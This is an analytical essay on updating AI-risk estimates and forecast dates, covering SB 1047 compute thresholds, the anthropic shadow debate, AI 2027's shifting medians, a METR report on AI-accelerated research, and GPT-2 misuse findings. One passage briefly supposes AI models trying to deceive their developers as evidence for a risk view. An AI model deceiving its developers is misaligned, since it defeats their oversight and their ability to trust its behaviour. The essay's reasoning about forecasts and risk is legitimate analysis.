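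Alexander's post wrongly gives 10^25 as the size above which SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill proposed in 2024, would have required exhaustive testing. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly gives the same figures. A lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 applies only to developers who fine-tune, or further train, a model that the bill already covers. Alexander may have been thinking of the EU AI Act, which uses 10^25.

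The correction helps Alexander's argument. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, so the bill would have covered no known model when legislators debated it. The bill would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but it made no forecast that any model would. It never became law, several developers have since trained models above the threshold, and no catastrophe has followed, but this hardly counts against people who only wanted developers to check for such risks.

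With compute thresholds, the size of the revision also depends on what counts as a milestone. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Suppose someone warned of a 2% chance of disaster for each tenfold increase in compute. If all thirty models pass without a disaster, that is one uneventful milestone, and a 50% credence in the warning falls to 49.5%. If they meant 2% for each model, it falls to 35%. The second calculation treats the models as thirty independent tests, which overstates the evidence because models of similar size and training probably share most of their dangers. As with Anthropic's "expect" and "could", people need to say which they mean before the result is in.

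Alexander also describes a pundit we should stop listening to. Before every election, Penny Panic announces that if the Republicans win, they will cancel elections and rule as dictators. They win, it doesn't happen, and she repeats the warning next time. The chance that a drug is toxic rises with the dose, and the chance that an old man dies rises with his age, but the chance of a dictatorship doesn't climb toward certainty with each election. So we should keep a low, fixed estimate and use Penny's record to decide how much her warnings add to it.

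How quickly we lose trust in Penny depends on the number she gave. If she said 90%, we thought a dictatorship almost impossible, and we considered her as likely to be right as we were, our estimate would be 45%. After three ordinary elections, it should fall to 0.09%. If she had said 2%, three ordinary elections would hardly affect our trust in her.

### Whether danger rises with capability

Alexander's argument works only if AI is more like the drug than like Penny's elections. Suppose the dangerous hypothesis gives a 1% chance of disaster at the first milestone, and the chance doubles at each later one, to 2%, 4% and 8%. If we start with even odds between this hypothesis and one with no risk, three quiet milestones lower our credence in the dangerous hypothesis to 48.2%. But our estimate of the chance of disaster at the next milestone rises from 0.5% to 3.9%, because the hypothesis now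 predicts an 8% chance rather than 1%. Someone who reasons this way can become less confident in the dangerous hypothesis after each quiet outcome and still be more worried about the next milestone.

Critics can dispute that the hazard rises with each milestone. Defences may improve along with AI systems, since people who have practised stopping the misuse of one generation of models, and have good models of their own to help, may be better prepared for the next. If Grace is right to doubt how much power intelligence brings, the hazard would also level off where worried people expect it to rise faster. If the hazard is flat or falling, we can learn a good deal about the next milestone from a run of quiet ones.

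The claim that AI must become dangerous eventually also doesn't establish the risk argument's conclusion, which is about extinction or something comparable. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. Few people would disagree, and criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. But no level of capability guarantees a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. The argument's premises about the systems' aims and the failure of safeguards also have to be true.

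Alexander advises readers to start with a graph of rising risk and not let each new warning sway their estimate. For an elderly politician, the graph is an actuarial table based on a great many deaths. The advice is also hard to apply to AI because no such table exists. Each person has to draw their own curve, and anyone who always draws the steep part just beyond the present can stay worried for ever. The doctor's patient could fairly ask what dose would convince the doctor that the drug was harmless. Likewise, someone who warns about AI should be able to name a level of capability by which, if they are right, disaster would probably have happened.

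### After a confident forecast

Alexander's argument defends people who gave low odds of disaster, but someone who gave high odds at a level that AI has now passed can't use it.

Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident in a view on which models at a certain level have a 70% chance of causing a disaster, and thinks there is no danger if the view is wrong. The overall chance of disaster is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If the models arrive and nothing happens, the forecaster should multiply the 4 to 1 odds on the view by 0.3, because a quiet outcome had a 30% chance if the view was right and was certain if it was wrong. That leaves odds of 1.2 to 1, or about 55% confidence in the view. If the view also implies a 70% chance of disaster at the next level, the overall chance there is 38%.

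The forecaster may reply that the next level is more dangerous, and that could well be true. But to bring the estimate back to 56%, the chance of disaster at that level would have to be 103% under the view. Moving the warning up a level and repeating the old number is therefore an arithmetic mistake, unless new evidence supports the view. For example, the models might have tried to deceive their developers, even though nobody was hurt. The forecaster would then have to say what the evidence is and how much it raises the estimate.

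We also need to know what the forecaster meant by the probability. "A 50% chance of disaster" may mean that releasing models at this level is like tossing a coin, in which case a quiet outcome halves the odds that the forecaster's view is right. But the forecaster may instead have been half convinced of a theory that made disaster certain. A single quiet outcome refutes that theory. The forecaster can propose a modified theory, but it needs its own support.

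The forecaster must publish the lower estimate as prominently as the first. A 38% chance of disaster is still alarming, so they need not stop worrying.

### Whether survivors can count their survival

The calculations so far treat a quiet outcome as evidence about the risk. Extinction complicates this, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, however large the risk was. Some conclude that our survival is not evidence about the risk at all. If they are right, a worried person need not lower their estimate of extinction risk after a quiet milestone.

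Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, made the best-known case for something like this, mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Given that humanity exists afterwards, the probability that the catastrophe happened is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

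If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven. The true chance is 5.5 times as high, so it seems that survivors who trust their own history will badly underestimate the danger. That ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues infer that we "should have no confidence" in historical estimates of the risk from events that would certainly kill everyone. Such events lie in what they call the anthropic shadow, the part of the possible past that no observer could find.

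*Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, a blog post, extends the idea from volcanoes to world politics. It suggests that if advanced AI is close and the anthropic shadow applies, we should expect increasingly weird and unlikely events, such as Russia's failure to win quickly in Ukraine.

Thomas (2024), the main critic, accepts the formula in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* but rejects the conclusion. If the true chance of an eruption is one in two, survivors will tend to find that eruptions happened in about one period in eleven. But survivors who find that rate shouldn't infer that the true chance is one in two, because if it were, they probably wouldn't have survived. Over twenty periods, humanity has about an 18% chance of surviving if the true rate is one in eleven, and about a 1 in 156,000 chance if it is one in two. Thomas shows that this evidence from survival cancels out the bias in the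 record, so the observed rate is a good estimate if the record is long enough.

Thomas imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars to show that observers should reason the same way when their own lives are at stake. Jill's existence doesn't depend on Earth's volcanoes, so she could have looked at Earth and found it dead. She instead sees that life there has lasted many generations, and she reasonably concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack has the same geological record. The only potentially relevant thing he knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, which isn't evidence about volcanoes, so he should draw the same conclusion.

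Much of the appeal of the idea of a shadow comes from a comparison with fishing. If a net has six-inch holes, you can't tell from a catch of only large fish how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas replies that this depends on why the holes are that size. If somebody who knew the pond made the net to catch every fish in it, the large holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish. Similarly, the fact that anyone is around to study Earth's history this late is evidence that the risk has been low.

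Jessica Taylor had reached a similar result in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, using the Cold War as an example. Suppose a cold war is equally likely to have a 99% or a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The probability of survival is 1% in the dangerous case and 90% in the safer one, so survivors should favour the safer case by 90 to 1. The probability of the dangerous case falls from 50% to 1.1%.

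Taylor checked this against the two standard theories of how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were a random observer in whichever universe is real. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we also give more weight to universes with more observers. In Taylor's example, the two theories give different initial estimates of the danger, 50% and 43.6%, but the same final odds of 90 to 1. The final odds match because all the worlds in which anyone lives after the Cold War have the same total population.

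Under SSA, other inhabited planets can make survival slightly weaker evidence of low risk, but most of the update remains. Readers discussed an example under Rose's (2024) forum post, also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, in which the risk of extinction is either one in two or one in ten, with even odds, and people survive one period. The ordinary calculation lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%. Lukas Finnveden found that SSA gives 38.5% if a second inhabited planet faces the same risk.

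We could remove the update altogether only by comparing ourselves with just the observers alive at a fixed moment, ignoring how unlikely it was that there would be any. Another participant, Trammell, knew of nobody who defends this rule. Alexander, who also took part, was less sure, and thought the anthropic shadow might be no weirder than other puzzles about observers. That is a fair point, but it isn't a reason to adopt this rule.

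The dispute matters less for AI than it may appear, because most of the predicted harms would leave plenty of observers. Under Ćirković and colleagues' formula, if a disaster has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 99% chance of surviving it, the ratio is 1.005 instead of 5.5. Even someone who believes in the anthropic shadow should therefore treat the absence of AI-designed epidemics, or of attacks on power grids that kill thousands, as ordinary evidence.

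Survival is most informative when people have faced the same risk for a long time. Thomas discusses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall of the risk of extinction from natural causes. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, which supports an annual risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than an annual risk of 7 in 100,000. People have lived with AI systems roughly as capable as today's for a year or two at most, and have not yet lived with more capable ones. Two years of survival are evidence against a view that puts the risk from present systems at 2% a year, but the likelihood ratio is only 0.96.

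## Revising a date that has passed

When a predicted date passes, the forecaster usually announces a later one. The original forecast often implies such a delay, and we can work out how long it should be. Moving the date can still look like evasion, especially if it happens repeatedly, as it did with peak oil.

### The hope function

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, calculated how our hope of finding something that may not be there should change as we search. In their main example, there is an 80% chance that a letter is in your desk, which has eight equally likely drawers. After you search four drawers without finding it, the chance that it is in the desk falls to 67%. But the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17%, because fewer drawers are left.

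Waiting works the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will automate AI research within ten years, spread evenly at 8% a year. The other 20% covers later dates and never. If L is the starting chance, n the number of years and i the number of quiet years so far, then:

chance that it still happens within the ten years = L × (n − i) / (n − i × L)

chance that it happens next year = L / (n − i × L)

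After five quiet years, the first formula gives 0.8 × 5 / (10 − 4), or 67%, for the rest of the ten years, and the second gives 0.8 / (10 − 4), or 13.3%, for the next year. The quiet years eliminated 40 of the original 100 percentage points. Of the remaining 60, 40 fall within the ten years, including 8 in the next year.

As with a danger that rises at each milestone, confidence that the event will ever happen can fall while worry about the next year grows. Falk and colleagues tell of the geneticist Raphael Falk, whose dean had said he might phone between 10 and 11 one morning. Falk was using ether to put flies to sleep so he could examine them, and they would wake and escape if a call interrupted him. By 10:30 he thought it less likely that the dean would call at all but was more nervous about starting another bottle of flies, and the formulas support both reactions.

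The estimated chance of catastrophe should change in proportion to the chance of the milestone. If our forecaster thinks automated AI research would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe, the estimate for the whole decade should fall from 16% to 13.3% after five uneventful years, while the estimate for the next year should rise from 1.6% to 2.7%.

The formulas also show how far the date should move. A forecaster's median date is the one by which they give the event a 50% chance. At 8% a year, that is six and a quarter years from the start. After five quiet years, it is eight and three quarter years from the start. The median moves six months later with each quiet year, so the remaining wait still gets shorter. After seven and a half quiet years, the chance that the event will happen within the ten years is down to 50%. From then on, the median lies beyond the ten years, and where it lies depends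 on how the forecaster divided the last 20% between later dates and never, which few forecasters specify.

If a forecaster gives the technology the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't arrived yet, the median date moves back a full year every year and never gets closer. That is consistent, but odd for a technology that is visibly improving. If the forecaster instead expected a sudden breakthrough, with a 40% chance in the first year, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and so on, the chance for the coming year falls from 40% to 33% after a first year without one. This forecaster shouldn't sound more urgent as time passes.

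Someone who was certain that an event would happen by a given date left no probability for later dates. In another of Falk and colleagues' examples, Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts hides a pearl, and he should stay certain unless all six turn out to be empty. Similarly, if a forecaster was certain that AI research would be automated within ten years, and it isn't, the forecast was wrong, and any new date needs a new argument.

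Moving the date later is correct if the original forecast gave later dates a reasonable share of the probability. If the forecaster moves it further than the event's failure to occur by then justifies on its own, they should be able to point to evidence that progress is slower than they thought, or to a mistake in the original forecast.

### Changes a forecaster could have seen coming

Yudkowsky's principle of conservation of expected evidence lets you predict the direction of your next change, as long as the change you expect on average is zero. People sometimes state it a little too strictly, as a rule that you should never be able to predict the direction. Our forecaster is 92% sure that the first year will be quiet and that the 80% will slip to 78.3%. In the other 8% of cases it will jump to 100%, so the average is still 80%. But someone who says 80% today and expects, on average, to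 say 60% next year should say 60% now.

We can test for this by checking whether a forecaster's revisions nearly always go in the same direction as the one before. If they do, an observer could do better than the forecaster by assuming that the next one will too.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test based on the size of the changes in a forecaster's probabilities. If p is the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, their uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is highest (0.25) when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For someone who updates correctly, movement must equal the fall in uncertainty on average. A person who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

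Their example is a bet that two fair coins will both land heads. The chance starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16 either way. The two amounts are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

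Suppose a forecaster gives this invented series of probabilities that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2027: 40%, 15%, 20%, 50%. The changes are 25, 5 and 30 percentage points, so the movement is 0.0625 + 0.0025 + 0.09, or 0.155. Uncertainty rose from 0.24 to 0.25, so the forecaster changed their mind a good deal and ended up slightly less certain. Whether or not the event then happens, the last change adds another 0.25, for a total movement of 0.405, about 1.7 times the 0.24 we would expect on average.

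This isn't enough to call the forecaster irrational, because a single series can easily be above average. If more than 5% of such series had a movement above 4.8, the average would be higher than 0.24. So 4.8 is a safe cutoff for calling one series irrational, and a forecaster would need more than fifty swings of 30 points to reach it. Augenblick and Rabin prove a lower cutoff of 2.69 for a series that starts at 50%, and they suspect from simulations that the true one is about 1.31, which is still more than three times the movement in our example.

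The test works better on many forecasts at once. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Overreacting to news or neglecting base rates can produce this excess movement. Beliefs move too little when people underreact to news or favour evidence for what they already believe. However, a single series of forecasts cannot show that a forecaster's beliefs move too little. A sceptic who answers 1% every year may be ignoring all the evidence, and it would take many questions to find out.

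Revisions to expected dates are even harder to test. Suppose someone's expected date for AI moves back and forth between 2027 and 2035. Eight years is a small change if they think AI could arrive at any time over several centuries, but a large one if they are sure it will arrive by 2036. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could be the likely result of correct updating unless we know how spread out the possibilities are. Forecasters who want their updating to be checked should therefore give the probability of the same event by the same date every time.

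### AI 2027 and its medians

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains some of the most closely watched dates in the AI debate. It depicts AI automating coding at the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, co-wrote the scenario.

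Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes 2027 as the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% after that. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%.

When the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates in December 2025, The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists errors in the press coverage. The Guardian, The Independent and others had compared the mode of the old forecast with the new model's result with every setting at its median value, which exaggerated the delay. They also took the default results on the group's website for Kokotajlo's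 view, but those results used Lifland's settings. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It had also put 2027 in the title of AI 2027, so it was understandable that readers took that year for the forecast.

A fair comparison uses medians for the same milestone, and the milestones have changed too. The group uses AGI to mean AI at least as good as the top human experts at almost all mental work. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

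| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

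### Why the dates moved later

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. In our evenly spread example, nine uneventful months would move the median by less than five months, so most of the change needs another explanation.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because the group expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. One reason for doubting the speedup was a randomised trial by METR, in which open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI tools.

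Other changes corrected mistakes. In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published a long attack on the original model. One version of that model assumed that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take only fifty months in total, so the model reaches tasks of unlimited length in just over four years, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. titotal argued that the group had given little reason to expect such a curve, and noticed that a graph the group had shared did not match its model. The group later acknowledged an error in the graph. When Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, the stated reasons were corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools can slow people down.

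We should treat slow progress and modeling mistakes differently as reasons for moving a forecast date later. Slow progress in 2025 is new evidence about AI that nobody had in April. A mistake in the model means the date forecast in April should have been later from the start, and it should also lower our trust in the group's next model.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt showed how the same evidence can affect near and distant dates differently. He had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress. It did not, so most of the ways to automate AI research fully before 2028 now seemed to need a breakthrough. But a year of steady progress was also a reason to trust the existing trend, which points to full automation by about 2033. Greenblatt thought this argument was reasonable but too weak to outweigh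 the lack of unusually fast progress.

### Grading the scenario

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after about 32 months (21 divided by 0.65), at the end of 2027, and end in mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

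The 65% figure depends on how one counts. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, reached 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's yearly revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the expected pace compared with a typical run of the original model, but at 0.66 times compared with the faulty graph. Counting every prediction separately gives an average pace of 75%. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the group sensibly preferred to average over categories, which gave the lower figure of 65%.

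A more serious complaint is that the average combines important measures with unimportant ones. An article on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the group itself estimated the speed-up of AI research, which is supposed to drive the whole takeoff, at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The high overall score came mostly from benchmarks and data centres. In reply, a defender of the scenario noted that the leading AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. That revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but not that AI is speeding up AI research.

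By August 2026 the group put the pace at 70–90%. By the simple sum, the takeoff would then begin between March and October 2027.

### Declaring the forecast dead early

During the slower period, some people concluded that the fast forecasts had failed. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on August 9, 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported this the next day. His post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces and endorses, does not name *AI 2027*. It describes a forecast in which the leading model improves itself, leaves the others behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence. Sacks wrote that the leading models instead performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths.

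These observations were mostly accurate. *AI 2027* had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025, but by the group's own grading the lead was two months at most. However, the scenario's takeoff was still more than a year away in August 2025, so its absence then could not refute the scenario. Suppose a race this close had a 50% chance if a fast takeoff was coming and an 80% chance if it wasn't. Someone who gave a fast takeoff a 20% chance should have lowered that to about 13.5%. Sacks did add that "this could change", which is hard to reconcile with declaring the forecasts wrong.

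*My AI Predictions for 2027*, by another sceptic, makes specific predictions that can be checked when the year is over. One of the scenario's authors replied that they also expected the milestones to come later than 2027, and asked by what date the sceptic thought there was a 50% chance of reaching them. Sacks should have been asked the same question, because a critic who says only that the milestones will come after 2027 may agree with the people they are criticising.

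### The dates move earlier

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project explained that, with new models, the length of coding tasks AI could complete had continued to grow quickly. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for this length from five and a half months to four.

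Another of Kokotajlo's changes is easier to question. The model counts AI as an automated coder once it can complete tasks of a certain length with 80% reliability. Kokotajlo cut that length from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. On a steady trend with a four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The judgment may be right, but it lowers the requirement instead of measuring how fast AI is approaching it, and critics would have been quick to notice if Kokotajlo had raised the requirement after a disappointing model.

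The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added a method that avoids the problem. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 times for an automated coder. After subtracting one, the increase from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. With the doubling time of 3.6 months suggested by Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be November 2027. The update combined three methods and gave slightly earlier dates than in April. The dates were still very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

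The AI Futures Project told a reader that uncertainty should fall on average as evidence comes in, "or else we're messing something up", but might rise if the dates moved later, because the probability would then be spread over more years. This is Augenblick and Rabin's principle applied to dates.

### The METR report

Three months later the forecasts moved again, by much more. METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies'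 models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

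When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, we should certainly trust the model less. Suppose we were 90% confident in the old model, which gave this speed-up a 4% chance, and 10% confident in a rival that gave it a 40% chance. If we were sure the speed-up was real, our confidence in the old model should drop to 47%.

But we have seen only an estimate of the speed-up. Suppose METR would report a speed-up like this 60% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The report is then 12% likely under the old model (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) and 30% likely under the rival. The likelihood ratio is 2.5 instead of 10, and our confidence in the old model drops only to 78%. The 4% is an upper limit and the other numbers are invented, but the example shows that most of the disagreement should be about how far to trust the report.

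One of the methods the group used to find its new dates also has a problem. The group kept the old model and threw out every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. In the few that were left, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. This procedure is right if the model is sound and we happen to live in one of its unlikely futures, but if the model is wrong, the remaining futures may match the estimate for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error and reached no firm conclusion. Wisely, they also used simple extrapolations that don't depend on the full model. Most of these gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one gave mid-2028.

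Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but now thinks people have moved too fast (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, it could have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks this faster growth is likely, because a company whose researchers were becoming more productive would have good reason to give them more computing power.

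Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers as productive as people have assumed. AI assistance alone could explain METR's result only if it made researchers work about seven times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that Anthropic would then rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep using the latest AI instead of an older model, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The two companies may differ, and the OpenAI question let people fall back on the older model, but the gap is very large.

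The leading companies are still overtaking one another, which supports part of Sacks's case. Google DeepMind seemed to have dropped out of the race by mid-2026 and then caught up in public benchmarks. Tadepalli takes this as evidence against the idea that whoever has the best internal models will pull away from everyone else. However, METR's findings make it harder to dismiss the idea that AI is helping to improve itself.

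Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revisions and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But Mowshowitz thinks many people were making up for an earlier failure to update, and asks what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to contain. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months, so under the predictability test, anyone who believed them and could guess what METR would find should have moved their date before the report came out.

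Kokotajlo's record gives this complaint some support. His median moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, from about 2070 to 2027. It then moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and in 2026 it has moved earlier three times. The direction reversed only twice in these eleven changes. If each change were equally likely to reverse or continue the previous one, there would be two or fewer reversals only about 5% of the time.

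The evidence is weaker than it looks from that figure. Some of the changes are one change announced in stages. Kokotajlo said the end of 2029 in August 2025 and "around 2030" in November. The group reconstructed the earliest dates from probabilities for other years, and the milestones have changed. A median also moves later just because time passes uneventfully. Lifland's dates show similar streaks, but he and Kokotajlo work together, so this is hardly a second case. Still, we would expect streaks from forecasters who respond to evidence too slowly, and people more often accuse this group of the opposite.

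The next few revisions should help settle whether November was different. If forecasters overreacted to METR's report, as Tadepalli believes, their dates will tend to move later again, and by more than the uneventful passage of time can explain. If they are still catching up, as Mowshowitz suggests, the dates will tend to move earlier. A forecaster who already expects either shift should change the date now.

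## When the capability arrives and the predicted harm does not

Many of the capabilities that people feared are already here, and the harm they expected has been small, late or absent. Before we lower a risk estimate because of this, we need some idea of why the harm did not follow. For AI to help someone do serious damage, four things usually have to happen:

1. An AI system has the dangerous capability.
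2. Someone who wants to do harm has access to it.
3. That person tries.
4. The defences fail.

A quiet outcome shows that at least one link in this chain did not hold, but not which one.

### Which link a quiet year tests

Suppose a worried person is 90% sure that AI can now help with some kind of attack. If it can, they see a 30% chance that somebody with access will try in the coming year, and a 30% chance that the attempt will get past the defences. They therefore put the chance of a successful attack that year at 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 8%. A sceptic puts it at 1%. A year without an attack is only weak evidence for the sceptic. The likelihood ratio is 0.919/0.99, or 0.93, so someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now give the worried one 48%.

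The worried person can also work out why the year was probably quiet:

| What happened | Chance before the year | Chance after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| AI lacked the capability | 10% | 10.9% |
| AI had it, but nobody tried | 63% | 68.6% |
| Somebody tried, and the defences held | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| An attack succeeded | 8.1% | 0% |

The most likely explanation by far is that nobody tried to cause the harm. Confidence that AI has the capability falls only from 90% to 89.1%, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI lacks it. Concluding that the defences work would be equally mistaken.

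Evidence about a single link can be worth much more than another quiet year. Suppose the sceptic's 1% comes entirely from trusting the defences, which they expect to fail 3% of the time instead of 30%. If the police announce that somebody tried and failed, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.97, or 0.72, which is stronger evidence than three quiet years. Another sceptic might say 1% because they doubt that AI has the capability, and a laboratory test of the capability would be more useful to them than news about the police.

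Multiplying chances like this can mislead. Each figure has to be the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones did, because the links affect one another. For example, more people will try once they hear that a tool works. Adding links can also make almost anything look unlikely. Ten links at 70% each give less than 3%, even if several of them are the same link described twice.

### GPT-2

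In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent paragraphs, and declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the feared uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. GPT-2 was modest by later standards. It often took a few tries to produce a good passage and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

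The announcement was a warning without a date or probability. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The first was 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. Each release was a small test of the warning, and OpenAI had partly committed to acting on the results. In August, after releasing a version half the size of the full model, OpenAI wrote that malicious use of that version could change its plan to release the rest.

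OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its accompanying findings let us check each step from capability to harm separately. The capability was at least partly there. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 for the half-size version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. Anyone could download the smaller versions. But although OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, it had found no code, documentation or actual cases. As far as OpenAI could tell, the third step had failed because hardly anyone had tried to misuse the model.

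The absence of observed harm counts as evidence only if someone would have noticed the harm. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text from the full GPT-2 model, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, and one post in a thousand came from GPT-2, about 98% of the flagged posts would be human. OpenAI also admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

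The finding should still have lowered people's estimates of misuse. Suppose someone thought there was a 40% chance that people were already misusing the smaller versions on a large scale, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would find strong evidence if they were. When OpenAI found none, that person's estimate should have dropped from 40% to 25%. But the finding couldn't cover the full model, which had only just come out.

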